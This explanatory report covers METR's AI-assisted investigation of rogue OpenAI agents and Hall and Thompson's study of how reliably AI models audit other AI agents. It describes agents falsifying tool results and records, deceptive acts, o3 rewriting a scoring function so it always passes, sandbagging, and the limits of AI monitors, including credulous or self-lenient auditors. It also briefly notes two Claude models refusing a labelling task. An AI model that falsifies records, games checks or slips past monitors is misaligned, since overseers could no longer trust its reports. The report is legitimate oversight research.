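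No agent had to keep the whole investigation in its context. The sweeps also pointed to specific transcript entries, so a later agent could reread the originals, which reduced the risk of losing evidence in a summary. But an agent that read one window couldn't tell that an entry mattered if the reason was in another transcript. The third step partly solved this by linking messages across transcripts.

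The merged database was still inaccurate. It contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the message board held. Wijk and colleagues attribute most of the excess to messages that agents had tried and failed to post, and some to duplicates. They didn't have time to inspect the context GPT-5.6 Terra received for its classifications.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the agents found tool results that showed the real time and estimated the times in between from the number of steps. METR needed these estimates to put events from different transcripts in order.

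### What people checked against the originals

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many of the original messages and parts of many transcripts, but an analysis agent had usually chosen those parts. They also read a few passages at random, which can expose evidence the agents never flagged. For three of the twelve sweeps, they didn't have time to read or use much of the final analysis.

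Some findings had much better checks than others.

| Finding | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts cover most of the activity | An agent traced 100 random messages | 93 exact actions found, six more probable authors, one message untraced |
| The reconstructed times are accurate | Software hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from their neighbours | Median error of 12 seconds, with 99.8% within five minutes |
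| The same | OpenAI supplied 20 exact times | Times taken from tool results were within seconds, and estimates within a few minutes |
| The message types are correct | People sampled messages inside and outside each category | No error rate reported |
| Accounts of individual episodes are fair | People read excerpts where they could | Some accounts remained unverified |

The test of the estimated times was easier than it looks, because known times tend to cluster. Where known times were sparse, estimates could be hours off, and the worst error was about nine hours. The time estimates are still the best-supported part of the method, because OpenAI's 20 times came from outside the analysis. The only way to check the accounts of what agents did and why was to read long and obscure transcripts.

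### The errors METR found

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting and found some good examples, but it also made many claims that didn't hold up when checked.

METR found other errors when two analyses disagreed. An early sweep for deception missed falsified tool results in some transcripts. Follow-up work found examples, so METR added a sweep specifically for altered records. The new sweep found at least 96 cases but missed several that the investigators already knew about from other sources. It also reported one case dated before the message board existed, which the investigators now think was a mistake.

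Errors of judgement were harder to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk said in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express) that the analysis was above all "very credulous". One analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues worry that similar summaries gave them too charitable a view of the agents, or made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

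About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change in future investigations.

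Better prompts reduced some of these problems. Wijk and colleagues still think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that without AI, this kind of investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

### When a second reading helped

Repeated searches found evidence that earlier ones had missed. OpenAI's second search doubled the number of messages traced, and the more specific sweep found falsified records that the general one had overlooked. Both repetitions also changed the method, so they don't show what an identical second run would have found. Once an agent has found a message's author, anyone can confirm the match by opening the transcript.

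A second analysis agent did not correct the misjudged case of deception, so a vote between the two would have confirmed the mistake. The second agent suggested that the first may have made the act sound too serious. One of its reasons was that the agent under review had approval from others on the message board. Semafor compared this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

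We can't tell from one case how often a second reader repeats the first one's error, but correlated errors like this are to be expected when the same model reads the same one-sided account. In a useful second reading, the agent would have something the first reader lacked, such as the original task instructions and an explicit question about who had the authority to approve the act.

### Hall and Thompson's test of AI auditors

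METR couldn't measure how often its analysis agents misjudged a transcript, because nobody had labelled the archive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used transcripts that people had labelled. Their main dataset, METR's MALT, contains records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. In October 2025, human reviewers marked misbehaviour in some of these records, and METR tested whether language models could find the same cases.

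Hall and Thompson reran the test with the two models METR had studied (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They tried to include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but it would have made the results harder to compare with METR's.

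An auditor can catch more misbehaviour if it also raises more false alarms, so auditors need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. With false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a high score, and about 80% of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do.

Every model agreed with the human reviewers on one clear example, in which OpenAI's o3 changed the scoring function so that it would always pass. The agent had described the trick in its reasoning. Agreement on such an easy case is weak evidence of how well the models judge harder ones, some of which the auditors missed.

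Reading each transcript twice and counting a flag from either reading would cut the share of sandbagging missed from 20% to 4% and raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 9.8%, if the errors in the two readings were independent. If the second reading repeated the first one's mistakes, the share missed would stay at 20%.

False alarms become a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. If 1% of 100,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, the auditor would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 4,950. A person would have to check all 5,750 flagged transcripts to find those 800, and would still miss the other 200 that contain sandbagging. Hall and Thompson therefore conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable when it is very important to catch almost every case.

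They consider the same auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If c is the share of bad transcripts an auditor catches, f is the share of harmless ones it flags, and q is the share it flags overall, then

true share = (q − f) / (c − f)

In the example, q is 5.75%, and the formula correctly gives 1%. But an accurate estimate depends on knowing f precisely. Wrongly assuming that f is 5.5% would lower the estimate to 0.3%, and assuming 4.5% would raise it to 1.7%. The method is therefore much more reliable for common behaviour than for rare behaviour.

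These error rates may also understate the errors an auditor would make on an archive like METR's. In MALT, each transcript records an agent working on a defined task, whereas the Hugging Face messages were hard to understand without extensive context. METR's sweeps also judged one window at a time. If an auditor wrongly flagged 5% of harmless windows, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 40% of harmless transcripts ten windows long.

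Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model judges models from the same company more leniently. That question applies to METR's investigation, in which one OpenAI model read the transcripts of another and of copies of itself. METR could usefully have had a different company's model repeat some of the sweeps, then looked at where the results disagreed.

### What transcripts can't establish

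Even a perfect reader would have had incomplete evidence, because some transcripts were missing pieces and about 7% contained falsified entries. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but more extensive ones might not be visible in the transcripts.

Even an accurate transcript shows only what an agent wrote and did. If an agent gives a reason for a step, an investigator can test that explanation by rerunning the model with the reason removed. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access for research. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, although an OpenAI researcher suggested that training might explain part of it.

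Before the investigation began, METR had asked for broader access than the investigators received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, the investigators could have tested explanations instead of only reading about them.

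Analysis agents can't find a motive in a transcript if the model never wrote it down, and written reasoning may also become less informative. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gives this as one reason for a change in the team's work (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

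The auditors did worse on Hall and Thompson's sandbagging cases than on reward hacking. Researchers typically made the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting those instructions from its reasoning. The missing instructions may not explain the whole gap, because the two behaviours also differ in other ways.

The Anthropic team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now focuses more on problems that affect safety today, including detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't express and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation influenced the decision. A model's activations can provide evidence on both.

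Suppose an agent writes that it believed a step was allowed, and the agent analyzing the transcript accepts this too readily. A tool that describes activations might show that the model represented the step as forbidden. This evidence doesn't depend on the agent's account, so it could correct an error that rereading the transcript would repeat. The tool's description would still need testing, because such tools, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder, also get details wrong.

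Adding internal evidence would also make the archive much larger. That autoencoder produces nearly 500 tokens per description, so applying it to all 3.9 billion tokens in the imagined archive could produce almost two trillion tokens. Reading them once would take more than three days at METR's highest rate. A practical investigation would first search the transcripts for the few decisions whose stated reasons matter most, then have interpretability agents examine the activations at those points. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have to restore access to the deactivated model before agents could do this.
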